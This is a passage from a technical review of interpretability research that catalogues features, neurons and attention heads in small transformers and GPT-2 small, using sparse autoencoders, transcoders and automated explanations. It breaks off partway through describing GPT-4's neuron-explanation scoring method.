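The letter in each dictionary's name stands for the transformer, since the team also trained a second one, B, from a different random start. A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384 and A/5, the largest, has 131,072. The team studied A/1 most, and A/1/3450 means feature 3450 in that dictionary.

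On a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of the features in A/1 never fired and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from their analysis, leaving 3,636 features. They could interpret almost none of the very rare features in their dictionaries and suspected that these were by-products of training.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered an explanation for the shortage of live features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024). Whenever a feature fires, the sparsity penalty pushes its activation down, and normally the feature's usefulness for the reconstruction pushes it back up. A feature that doesn't yet have a useful direction gets only the downward push, so training nearly silences it. In very wide dictionaries this happened to most features. The shortage may therefore be a fault of the training method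 and only weak evidence of how many features the model has.

### How much people read and how much machines scored

One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn wrote an interpretation of each one and awarded up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fit it, and 3 for how specific it was.

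Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a reader sees only their strongest activations, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. Even if all 162 had been features, they would have been only 4.5% of the working features in A/1.

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a zero meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The gap is very large and probably real, despite the test's reliance on a single rater and blinding that may have been weak because features fire much more rarely than neurons. The absolute score of 12 is less certain. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so equal intervals underweight them, and the interpretations fitted the weaker intervals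 less well. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 had the same problem.

The neurons scored zero, while Cammarata's cut-down InceptionV1 had ten clear neurons, perhaps because Hebrew text and DNA sequences are much rarer than edges and curves.

Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, covered far more of the dictionary. It read 49 examples for each feature and wrote a short description. In a fresh session, it used the description to predict the feature's activations on 60 other nine-token snippets. The predictions tracked the true activations much better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens in a list, half of them random, a feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

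The first of these tests is easier than real use. About half the snippets came from text chosen because the feature fires on it, but a typical feature fires on only one in a thousand to one in a million tokens. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the results to match real frequencies, many features scored close to zero.

Suppose, for example, that a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and its description covers every firing but also wrongly covers one token in 1,000. In 100,000 tokens, the description predicts about 101 firings, only one of which is real. The team regarded this weighting as principled but thought it favoured overly narrow descriptions. That complaint is fair if the aim is to compare features with neurons, but anyone using the catalogue to predict when features fire would get these false positives.

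### One feature in detail

For a few features, the team went well beyond reading examples. The most thorough case is A/1/3450, which they describe as a feature for Arabic script, used in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu among other languages. To test this they needed a definition of Arabic script that did not depend on the feature, so they gave each string $s$ a score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

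The score is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. The score is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The feature is more specific to Arabic script when it fires strongly. The share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

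A/1/3450 does not fire on all Arabic script. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the definite article), where another feature, A/1/3134, fired instead. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 fires only on the second, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between A/1/3450 and the score was 0.74. So "Arabic script" describes the group of features well but is slightly broad for A/1/3450 alone.

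*Effect on output.* With $a$ for the feature's activation and $d$ for its decoder direction, the feature changes the scores of all possible next tokens by roughly

$$a \, d \, W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{unembed}}$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ carries the neurons' activations into the residual stream and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the residual stream into one score per token. (This ignores a rescaling step before the output.) For most tokens the change is close to zero, but a small separate group, mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them, gets a clear boost. When the team deleted the feature while the model read Arabic, its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also fixed the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, and the text it generated fitted the description.

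Someone reading through the list of neurons would almost certainly have missed the Arabic script feature. The team searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one instance. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

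The same tests gave similar results for features that respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols). But agreement with the scores varied, partly because the scores were imperfect. The DNA feature fired on "TGG AGT", which the team's formula rejected because of the space. The base64 feature's correlation was only 0.38. The team mostly blamed the formula, which was so broad that it included hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature.

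Bricken and colleagues say they chose all four features because a simple formula could define each one. Most features in A/1 are more like a feature for text about fantasy games, which has no such formula. The four have also been tested much more thoroughly than nearly all the other entries.

### Feature splitting

A/0 has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In A/1, three features fire on base64 strings. One of them, A/1/2357, fires more on letters, and another fires more on digits.

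The distinction between letters and digits matters because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is not a digit. The digit feature promotes largely the same tokens as the letter feature, but boosts digits much less.

The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces make 24 bits, which base64 splits into 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g, so "ICAgICAg" is six spaces. The team decoded the top examples for all three features and found readable text only in the third feature's examples, so this feature, which nobody had gone looking for, seems to pick out base64 that encodes ordinary text.

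A/2 has many more base64 features, and other features split in a similar way. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different kinds of writing. A/0 has one for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while A/2 has a narrower one for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Some features in the larger dictionaries seem to represent successive pieces of one memorised sentence from software licences.

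This makes it hard to say what a finished list would be. A/0's base64 entry was accurate, and so are the three that replaced it, but neither dictionary shows how far the splitting will go. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, arranged in tight clusters, which a small dictionary summarizes. On this view a finished list exists but nobody has reached it, since they kept finding more and rarer features as they trained larger dictionaries. They also considered that some features might form continuous families. If a model represented the date of an event as a point on a smooth curve, for example, a dictionary could have a feature for each century, decade or year, and none of these would be the right number of features.

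If there were a right number of features, the reconstruction error might fall quickly until the dictionary reached that number and then level off. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) describes an unsuccessful search for this pattern in small networks that classify handwritten digits. A low error required either many active features per image or about as many features as images in the dataset. The researchers said they also had no clear evidence that they had found the "true features", or all of them, in language models.

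The sparsity penalty may also cause some of the splitting. It favours one combined feature over two separate ones, as in the earlier example of French recipes, so it could create a feature for "the in physics" even if the model represents "the" and physics separately. Bricken and colleagues thought at least some of the combined features were real. Separate features alone would add their effects, promoting everything that tends to follow "the" and everything common in physics. A combined feature can promote just the nouns that follow "the" in physics, which gives a sharper prediction. This explains why a model might learn combined features, but it doesn't show which of the hundred features for "the" are combined features the model learned.

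### How a larger dictionary can lose a concept

Nabeshima, in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the narrow features often don't add up neatly to the broad one, which makes splitting more of a problem. Nabeshima trained dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 features on a four-layer model of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

The 300-feature dictionary has a feature for female words, which fires on girls' names and on words like "she", "her" and "girl". The 1,000-feature dictionary has one that looks almost the same, but it often doesn't fire on Lily and Sue, which have their own features. Each of those name features includes the female meaning in its decoder direction, so the dictionary still reconstructs the activation well, using one active feature instead of two. But an accurate description of the female-words feature must now list exceptions, a problem known as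 feature absorption. In a dictionary of 25,000 features, the closest match to the original feature fires only on variants of "she", so a reader would find many names but no sign that the model groups some of them as female.

Nabeshima's remedy is to train one dictionary as if it were several nested ones. At each step, the method computes the loss for the whole dictionary and for nine shorter lists taken from its beginning. The shorter lists exclude later features, so a "female words" feature near the front has to cover Lily even if a later feature is specific to that name. The resulting 25,000-feature dictionary kept a feature that correlated 0.98 with the original. It reconstructed activations slightly worse at the same sparsity, often about as well as an ordinary dictionary 40% of its size, and it still had some holes.

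So a catalogue can gain thousands of entries and still become less complete, because it can lose features for broad concepts. Adding features won't necessarily complete the list unless the method also preserves the broad ones.

### What A/1 leaves out of the layer

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with A/1's reconstruction, they recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides. The largest dictionary, A/5, recovered 94.5%.

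A/5 has 32 times as many features as A/1, or five doublings, and the missing share fell from 21% to 5.5%. If each doubling removed the same proportion of what was missing (about 23%), reaching 1% would take more than six further doublings, or about 11 million features for a layer of 512 neurons. Two points can't establish a curve, but the estimate fits the long tail of rare features that the team expected. Better training would help, and in a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers called their newer setup a significant improvement.

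Bricken and colleagues said this was the question they were least able to answer. They believed their features still had some polysemanticity hidden in weak activations, and that some features were not cleanly interpretable. The 79% therefore should not be treated as the share of the layer that anyone understands. They also thought the baseline was too easy. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

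The 79% figure also relies on the features' exact activations, which come from the autoencoder. A stricter test would use only activations predicted from the written descriptions. The team estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens, and left it for later work.

### Whether the features belong to the text or the model

An autoencoder learns from activations, which reflect both patterns in the text and what the model has done with them. Its dictionary could therefore be mostly a catalogue of patterns in the Pile's text.

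Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and training a dictionary on the result. Many of the resulting features fired on only one token, such as "span" or "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. But when Claude described the features and predicted their activations, the shuffled model's features got a higher median score than A/1's, because single-token features are easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

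The output tests separated the two models. Claude's guesses about promoted tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model, and human scoring also favoured A/1. The autoencoder has no access to the weights between the MLP layer and the output, so if a feature that fires on Arabic also promotes Arabic, the match must come from the model. I think this answers the strongest version of the worry, at least for the features that pass.

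Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general objection. It argues that researchers want to find the features a model uses in its computations, but that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations instead.

One commenter imagined activations that lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and a next layer that only rotates the plane. A sparse autoencoder would cut the curve into pieces and assign a feature to each. Every feature could have an accurate description, but the layer rotates all points in the same way and makes no use of the pieces. A transcoder would learn the same pieces and match each to its rotated copy, and the essayists agreed that ordinary transcoders share the problem. Researchers also can't tell from activations whether a model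 given red and blue squares and circles uses "red" and "square" separately or "red square" as one unit.

Several replies in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* recommended testing features as Bricken and colleagues had, by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. The authors accepted that this gives some evidence but thought it too weak to identify the model's own features, because a direction close to the right one would also pass. The geometry supports this objection, since a step along a direction 30 degrees away from the one that the later weights respond to still has 87% of the effect (the cosine of 30 degrees). Passing the test therefore shows only that the model uses something near the feature, and the Arabic feature's poor specificity at low activation might be a sign of a slightly wrong angle.

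Another commenter replied that most of the value lies in learning which human concepts a model represents, even if the model divides them up differently. That may well be enough for many uses, but a complete catalogue would have to list the model's own parts.

### Other small models

Neel Nanda quickly replicated the basic result. In a comment published with the paper, he described training an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and finding a significant fraction of the features interpretable. About 92% of the features were spread over many neurons, and only 4% corresponded mostly to a single neuron. More than half of the features in the dictionary almost never fired.

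Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues had more mixed results in *Reading The Dictionary*. They trained a one-layer transformer on a little under 2 billion tokens and made dictionaries of 512 to 16,384 features. Some features were clear, such as one for Japanese legal terms. But they guessed that more than half the features that made sense from their activating text did not promote matching tokens. They said their calculations might be wrong, although steering the model with the promoted tokens produced text that fitted those tokens. If their guess is right, those features lack the best evidence that a feature belongs to the model, which is a match between what activates it and what it promotes. Part of the reason could be that their transformer had less than 2% as much training as Anthropic's.

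They also found that the number of active features stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. This could mean that they had found everything in the model, or that training had failed to make use of the extra slots. Anthropic's account of dying features predicts much the same result in the second case, so a count of active features can't distinguish the two.

Before the Anthropic paper, Logan Smith tried the method on one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith trained two dictionaries and treated a close match between features in the two as a sign that a feature was real. This gave more than 600 features, about 4–8% of the 8,000 to 16,000 that Smith expected the layer to have.

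Smith checked the 70 best-matched features by hand, spending about two minutes on each, and examined one at length. That feature fires on dollar signs that open a mathematical formula, and adding the word "sold", which suggests money, sharply reduces its activation. Many of the poorly matched features were dead. But after training on more data, Smith found more meaningful features among them, so each dictionary had real features that the other lacked. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, now hosts later dictionaries for a version of the same model.

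TinyStories models might be easier to catalogue completely, since they only have to represent simple stories. Nabeshima's *tinymodel* is a four-layer model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, released with a transcoder for each MLP layer and a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer's output. A user can look up the activation of any feature in these by number, but the package does not include descriptions of what the features respond to.

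Writing a description of every feature would be a lot of work, even for a one-layer transformer. *How polysemantic can one neuron be* examines a dictionary for a two-layer TinyStories model, in which more than 400 features have the same neuron as their main direction, and labels some of those features. The most interpretable ones were not mostly aligned with any single neuron.

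## GPT-2 small and its many partial catalogues

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is a weak language model by current standards. Researchers still usually choose it for cataloguing neurons and features because it has all the standard parts of a larger transformer, takes little compute to run, and has been studied so widely that new results are easy to compare with old ones. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, chose it partly because it had become a "prototypical object of study". Several groups have catalogued its parts, but each listed a different kind of part or divided the same part differently.

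GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Of its 124 million parameters, about 57 million are in the MLP layers, about 28 million in the attention heads, and about 39 million in the embeddings for its 50,257 tokens.

### Three ways to divide the residual stream

Bloom trained 12 sparse autoencoders, one for each layer. Each has 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, and took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens. Nearly all the features in the later layers were alive, compared with 80–86% in the first four. In total, about 277,000 features were alive.

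The reconstructions are good but get worse with depth. In the first layer, the dictionary explains 99% of the variance, and using its output in place of the real activations raises the model's loss from 3.3 to 3.32. In the last layer, it explains 93% and the loss rises to 3.57, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 24%. Each loss figure comes from replacing the activations at one layer only. The number of active features per token also rises, from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth. Bloom points out that activations get larger with depth while the sparsity penalty stayed the same, so training pushed less hard for sparsity in the later layers. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that later layers represent more things at once.

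Bloom released the dictionaries without analysing them much. The post gives a few example features, such as one for the word "President" that promotes presidents' first names, and one for short passages of thanks or apology. The total of 277,000 features can't be used as a count of concepts, because the same concept may have a feature in several neighbouring layers. Bloom suggested finding these duplicates as a project for newcomers.

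The dictionaries OpenAI released in June 2024 cover the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and come in two sizes. According to Neuronpedia, the larger residual stream dictionaries have 131,072 features each, more than five times as many as Bloom's. With one dictionary per layer, they total about 1.6 million features for a residual stream of 768 numbers.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, went in the other direction and looked for at most 768 directions per layer. They used independent component analysis, a classical method that searches for directions along which the activations look as little as possible like a bell curve. The intuition is that a meaningful direction should be quiet on most tokens and very active on a few. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis:

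$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of } (z-\bar z)^4}{\big(\text{average of } (z-\bar z)^2\big)^2} - 3$$

where $z$ is the reading along the direction and $\bar z$ is its average. A bell curve scores 0, while a switch that is on for one token in 1,000 scores about 995.

The annotators sampled 50 GPT-2 small components at random and labelled 44 with high confidence. They also had to write sentences that should activate a component and matching sentences that should not, which is a better check than reading top examples. One component for gaming language scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

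I would not read the 44 out of 50 as evidence that a short list is nearly complete. Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context to activate, so the method is biased towards the directions that are easiest to describe. Nearly half the sampled components responded mainly to a particular word. Annotators also labelled only the stronger side of each component, although the positive and negative sides can mean different things.

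So the same stream has catalogues with up to 768, 24,576 and 131,072 units per layer, and all of them contain plenty of sensible entries. This is the problem of choosing a dictionary size again, now in a model with twelve layers. (Suites for newer model families such as Gemma and Llama have it too.)

### What the 144 attention heads do

Researchers had already described what some attention heads in GPT-2 small do. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) went through all 144 in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

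They first trained a dictionary for each attention layer. Each head produces a vector of 64 numbers, and the autoencoder receives the 12 vectors from one layer joined end to end. A feature's decoder direction can therefore be cut into 12 pieces, one per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the piece of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j} \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

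A feature spread evenly over the layer would give each head a share of about 8%. If one head's piece has length 0.9 and the other eleven pieces have length 0.1 each, that head's share is 45%.

For each head, Rob Krzyzanowski read the ten features with the largest shares and looked for a common theme. That is up to 1,440 features, or about 0.5% of the total if the other dictionaries are as large as the 24,576-feature one for the third layer. The method is designed to pick features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses anything several heads do together.

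Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. In the middle layers the features became more abstract, with groups for related verbs, for reasoning and justification, and for time and distance. The last layer went back to mostly grammatical adjustments. The inspection recovered several known types of head:

- Induction heads continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has now reached "A" again, they promote "B".
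- Previous-token heads copy information from the token just before.
- Duplicate-token heads detect that a token has already appeared.
- Successor heads promote the next item in an order, such as 17 after 16.

It also turned up new types, such as a head that copies prepositions from earlier in the text.

Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had exactly two themes. The estimate depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 (the head numbered 10 in layer 5, counting from zero) track some kind of context, but the contexts are unrelated. The team therefore counted it as having several roles, but someone else might call it a general context head. The estimate could also be too low, since a head with ten related features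 may have an eleventh that does something different.

The features of head 10.2, one of the mixed heads, suggested that it both copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and completes the random-looking ends of web addresses. To check this without using the dictionaries, the team deleted each head in that layer in turn. Deleting 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

The features also showed that the label "induction head" was too coarse. It had been applied to both heads 5.1 and 5.5, but the top features of 5.1 fired only when at least two tokens in a row had been repeated. On random repeated sequences, 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction would pick when only one token matched, and more than 0.7 when two or more matched. Head 5.5 already reached 0.7 with one match. The team then took real text with long repeats and changed one earlier token so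 that only one token still matched. This attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in 5.1 but stayed at 0.43 in 5.5.

These dictionaries are less reliable in some layers than others. The team read 30 random live features per layer and judged 80% interpretable on average, with a low of 60% in layer 8. With a sample of 30, that 60% is compatible with a true figure of about 41% to 77%. The share of loss recovered ranged from 76% to 99%.

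A more basic gap is that Kissane and colleagues left half of the attention layer unexplained. Their features describe what a head writes once it has attended to a token, but not why it attended to that token rather than another.

Head 10.7 has been studied much more closely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined it across the model's whole training distribution and found one main role. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head weakens that prediction. In "all's fair in love and", for instance, it would make a second "love" less likely. This account explains 76.9% of the head's impact and is probably the most complete for any part of GPT-2 small.

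### MLP features from transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders trained on GPT-2 small matched or beat sparse autoencoders at every sparsity level tested. They also tested whether someone could describe a feature from the weights, without reading any of the text that activates it, but they did not count how many features are interpretable in this model.

The dot product of a token's embedding with a feature's encoder vector gives the token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first layer, the tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Features in later layers can then be described through the earlier features that feed into them.

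In one of these blind studies, the researchers picked feature 355 in layer 8 and traced what made it fire on a passage hidden from them. The current token contributed through features for semicolons, and earlier tokens through features for an opening bracket, surnames, and years such as 1973. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this when they looked at the text.

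I find this more convincing than a description written from top examples, because the guess could easily have been wrong. But each feature took a lot of work, and the team did only a few. They also treated the attention patterns as given, as Kissane and colleagues had.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) went back to individual neurons and asked which ones reappear when the same model is trained from a different random initialization. They expected these neurons to be more likely to have a single meaning.

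They used five replicas of GPT-2 small. For each neuron $i$ in the first, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation with a set of random mixtures of neurons, since some match will always turn up by chance:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\, \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\, \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

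Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in model $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches correlate at 0.8 and the mixtures at 0.2, it scores 0.6. The team called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, but said that no threshold is principled.

By this standard 4.16% of the neurons are universal, or about 1,530 of the 36,864. In GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 neurons, the number was 1,253, a smaller share and also a smaller count. The team sorted many of these neurons into families, with most of the published examples coming from GPT-2 medium:

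- Unigram neurons fire on one word or piece of a word. An alphabet neuron fires on a single letter and, less strongly, on tokens that begin with it. There were universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before, for example if it contains a comma.
- Position neurons depend only on how far into the text the token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to things like negation, plurals or verb forms.
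- Semantic neurons respond to topics or settings, such as medical writing or places in Canada.

Other neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years, suppression neurons do the reverse, and partition neurons promote one part of the vocabulary and suppress the rest. Suppression neurons fire more often when the token they suppress does come next. Gurnee and colleagues think they fire when, for example, a year is plausible but not certain. A list based only on effects would therefore mislead readers about when suppression neurons fire.

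A stranger type, the entropy neuron, has little direct effect on the tokens' relative scores. It adds a large vector to the residual stream, which the model rescales just before the output, so everything else in the stream shrinks. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the model gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving the scores to 2 and 1 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The neuron makes the prediction less confident while leaving the order of the tokens nearly the same. The replica of GPT-2 small has one such neuron and another that makes predictions more confident.

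Some neurons turn attention heads off by making them attend to the first token of the text, where there is usually little to copy.

The 4% doesn't measure how many neurons have a clear meaning, because a neuron with a clear meaning could exist in only one replica, or could match a pair of neurons in another replica that together do what it does. The list of families carries over to OpenAI's model, but the entries for individual neurons don't, because the replicas have their own weights. An entry for neuron 500 in a replica, for example, gives no information about neuron 500 in OpenAI's model.

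A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Deleting them raised the loss significantly, and deleting those in the first layer had an especially large effect on the output. These findings make it less likely that universal neurons are a passing accident of training, but they don't help catalogue the other 96% of neurons.

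### The last MLP layer, neuron by neuron

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to account for every neuron in the final MLP layer of OpenAI's original GPT-2 small. The result is a pseudocode program with 27 named neurons. Balogh calls the remaining neurons, about 3,040 of them, opaque.

Seven of the 27 are "consensus" neurons, which fire on most tokens and seem to indicate that the text is going normally. The other 20 belong to an "exception handler", which is active on the 11.3% of tokens where neuron 2123 fires strongly. Five of these 20 neurons almost always fire together and promote common words such as "the" and "in". Ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five detect boundaries such as the ends of paragraphs.

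Less than 1% of the layer's neurons therefore have a name, and the named ones contribute little to the model's predictions. Deleting all 20 exception neurons raises perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only 2.1%, and deleting neuron 2123 alone changes it by less than 0.1%. Balogh accepts that the program describes which neurons fire together but does not show what controls the layer.

Balogh also reports that the layer helps when few consensus neurons fire and does harm when five or more do. It raises the average probability of the correct token by 0.187 when none fire and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven do. I doubt that "harm" is the right word, because the model was trained to maximise the average logarithm of that probability, which can rise while the average probability falls. Suppose the layer lowers the correct token's probability from 0.95 to 0.92 on nine tokens and raises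 it from 0.001 to 0.1 on a tenth. The average probability falls by 0.017, but the loss improves from 0.74 to 0.31. Even with all seven neurons firing, the layer moved 7,674 correct tokens into first place and only 3,530 out of it.

Balogh repeated the search in the other layers and found no comparable structure, so this approach does not seem likely to work for the remaining 33,792 neurons.

### Neuronpedia as a shared record

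Most of these lists are now on one website, Neuronpedia. Its founders first collected explanations of neurons from volunteers, then switched to hosting sparse autoencoders for researchers, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. The site's *GPT2-Small* page lists eight releases, including both OpenAI sets, Bloom's dictionaries and the attention dictionaries. The site added the model's MLP neurons and Liu and Han's components in November 2026. The page also has HeadVis, a viewer that plots the model's 144 attention heads by measures such as how strongly they perform induction, as the Transformer Circuits Thread describes. The page lists no transcoders.

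A typical entry is feature 14879 of Bloom's dictionary for layer 6. Neuronpedia gives two machine-written explanations for it, one about "directions or instructions" indicated by the word "head" and the other about the word "head" in various contexts. The entry also lists the tokens the feature promotes most and least, and gives its density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.025%. Entries can also show the passages that activate the feature most and let users try their own text. The launch announcement calls such testing crucial because top examples can mislead.

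The promoted tokens for feature 14879 include "canon", "butt", "liner", "hunter" and "quarters". All of them complete a word that begins with "head", such as "headbutt" or "headquarters". Neither explanation mentions this, so the page's list of promoted tokens describes the feature better than the explanations do.

Other entries are worse. The first neuron of the first layer has one explanation about names of people and places, and another about a particular basketball player and repeated numerals, and Neuronpedia shows no score for either. For one MLP feature in layer 6, a user wrote that it fires on "it" and the next word or two, while the machine's version is possessive pronouns and the word "mission". Some features have no explanation at all. (OpenAI's scored descriptions of neurons cover a larger relative, GPT-2 XL.)

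The site is a very useful index, but it lists the catalogues side by side without merging them. An entry for an attention feature shows which heads contribute to it, and a reader can look up features with similar directions. But the page doesn't establish that a feature in one dictionary and a neuron in another are parts of the same mechanism.

### How much of the model the known circuits reach

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, so circuits are the natural way to connect entries in different catalogues. Some of the best-known circuits are in GPT-2 small.

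In the indirect object task, the prompt describes something "John and Mary" did together and stops where John is about to give an object to someone. The model has to continue with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others pass this information to the end of the prompt, and the name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads involved in the task in their original analysis.

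That analysis left open how the model marks the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found three features suggesting that the model tracks whether the name came before or after the word "and". To test this, they changed the names and added text at the start and in the middle, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The attention layers' outputs on these sentences still preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. The features improved the explanation, but it is closely tied to one way of writing the sentence.

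For the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should predict a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that MLP layer 10 is important for this task, and traced its input through head 9.1. The main transcoder features fire on years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. Features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons when fewer than 24 were used. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

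| Account | Main components | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 26 heads | Sentences with two names, one repeated |
| Greater-than | MLP layer 10, head 9.1 | 100 prompts with a range of years |
| Long and short induction | Heads 5.1 and 5.5 | Text that repeats an earlier sequence |
| Copy suppression | Head 10.7 | All text, for 76.9% of the head's impact |
| Exception handler | 27 neurons in the last MLP layer | All text, as a description of firing patterns |

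These accounts involve roughly 30 distinct heads, about a fifth of the total, and cover two of the twelve MLP layers in detail. The range of inputs they explain is much narrower than these counts suggest, because the first two accounts each describe what their components do in only one kind of sentence. My guess is that the two kinds together account for well under one in a thousand of the model's predictions on ordinary text. Copy suppression and induction apply far more widely, but each is only one influence on a prediction.

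Nobody has produced a single account of GPT-2 small that joins its heads, neurons and features and predicts what the model will do on ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues can trace a feature back through earlier attention layers, but not through the MLP layers in between, because those layers are nonlinear. Transcoders make it possible to trace features through the MLP layers. Both methods take the attention patterns from a real run of the model, so neither can predict which earlier words the heads will attend to. Work in 2025 and 2026 has catalogued more neurons and directions and added evidence that some of them matter, but it has not shown how to predict the attention patterns.

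## Machine-written descriptions for every neuron

The catalogues of GPT-2 small stayed incomplete mostly because people had to read the examples. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to read the examples instead. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, was published with a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had earlier labelled image patches by hand for the curve detector study.

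A catalogue of machine-written descriptions can cover every neuron even if some of the descriptions are wrong. A count of described neurons would include neuron 2771 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has a Neuronpedia entry in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote that no specific pattern or word activates the neuron. GPT-4 Turbo also called it "Neuron 4", probably a leftover from the prompt.

### Explain, simulate, score

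The method has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and record how strongly each neuron fires on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts on which a neuron fires most strongly, with an activation from 0 to 10 next to every token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
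4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The first two steps are as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe them. In the third step GPT-4 acts as a "simulator". Its prediction for a token is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each one. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages over all tokens, the score is

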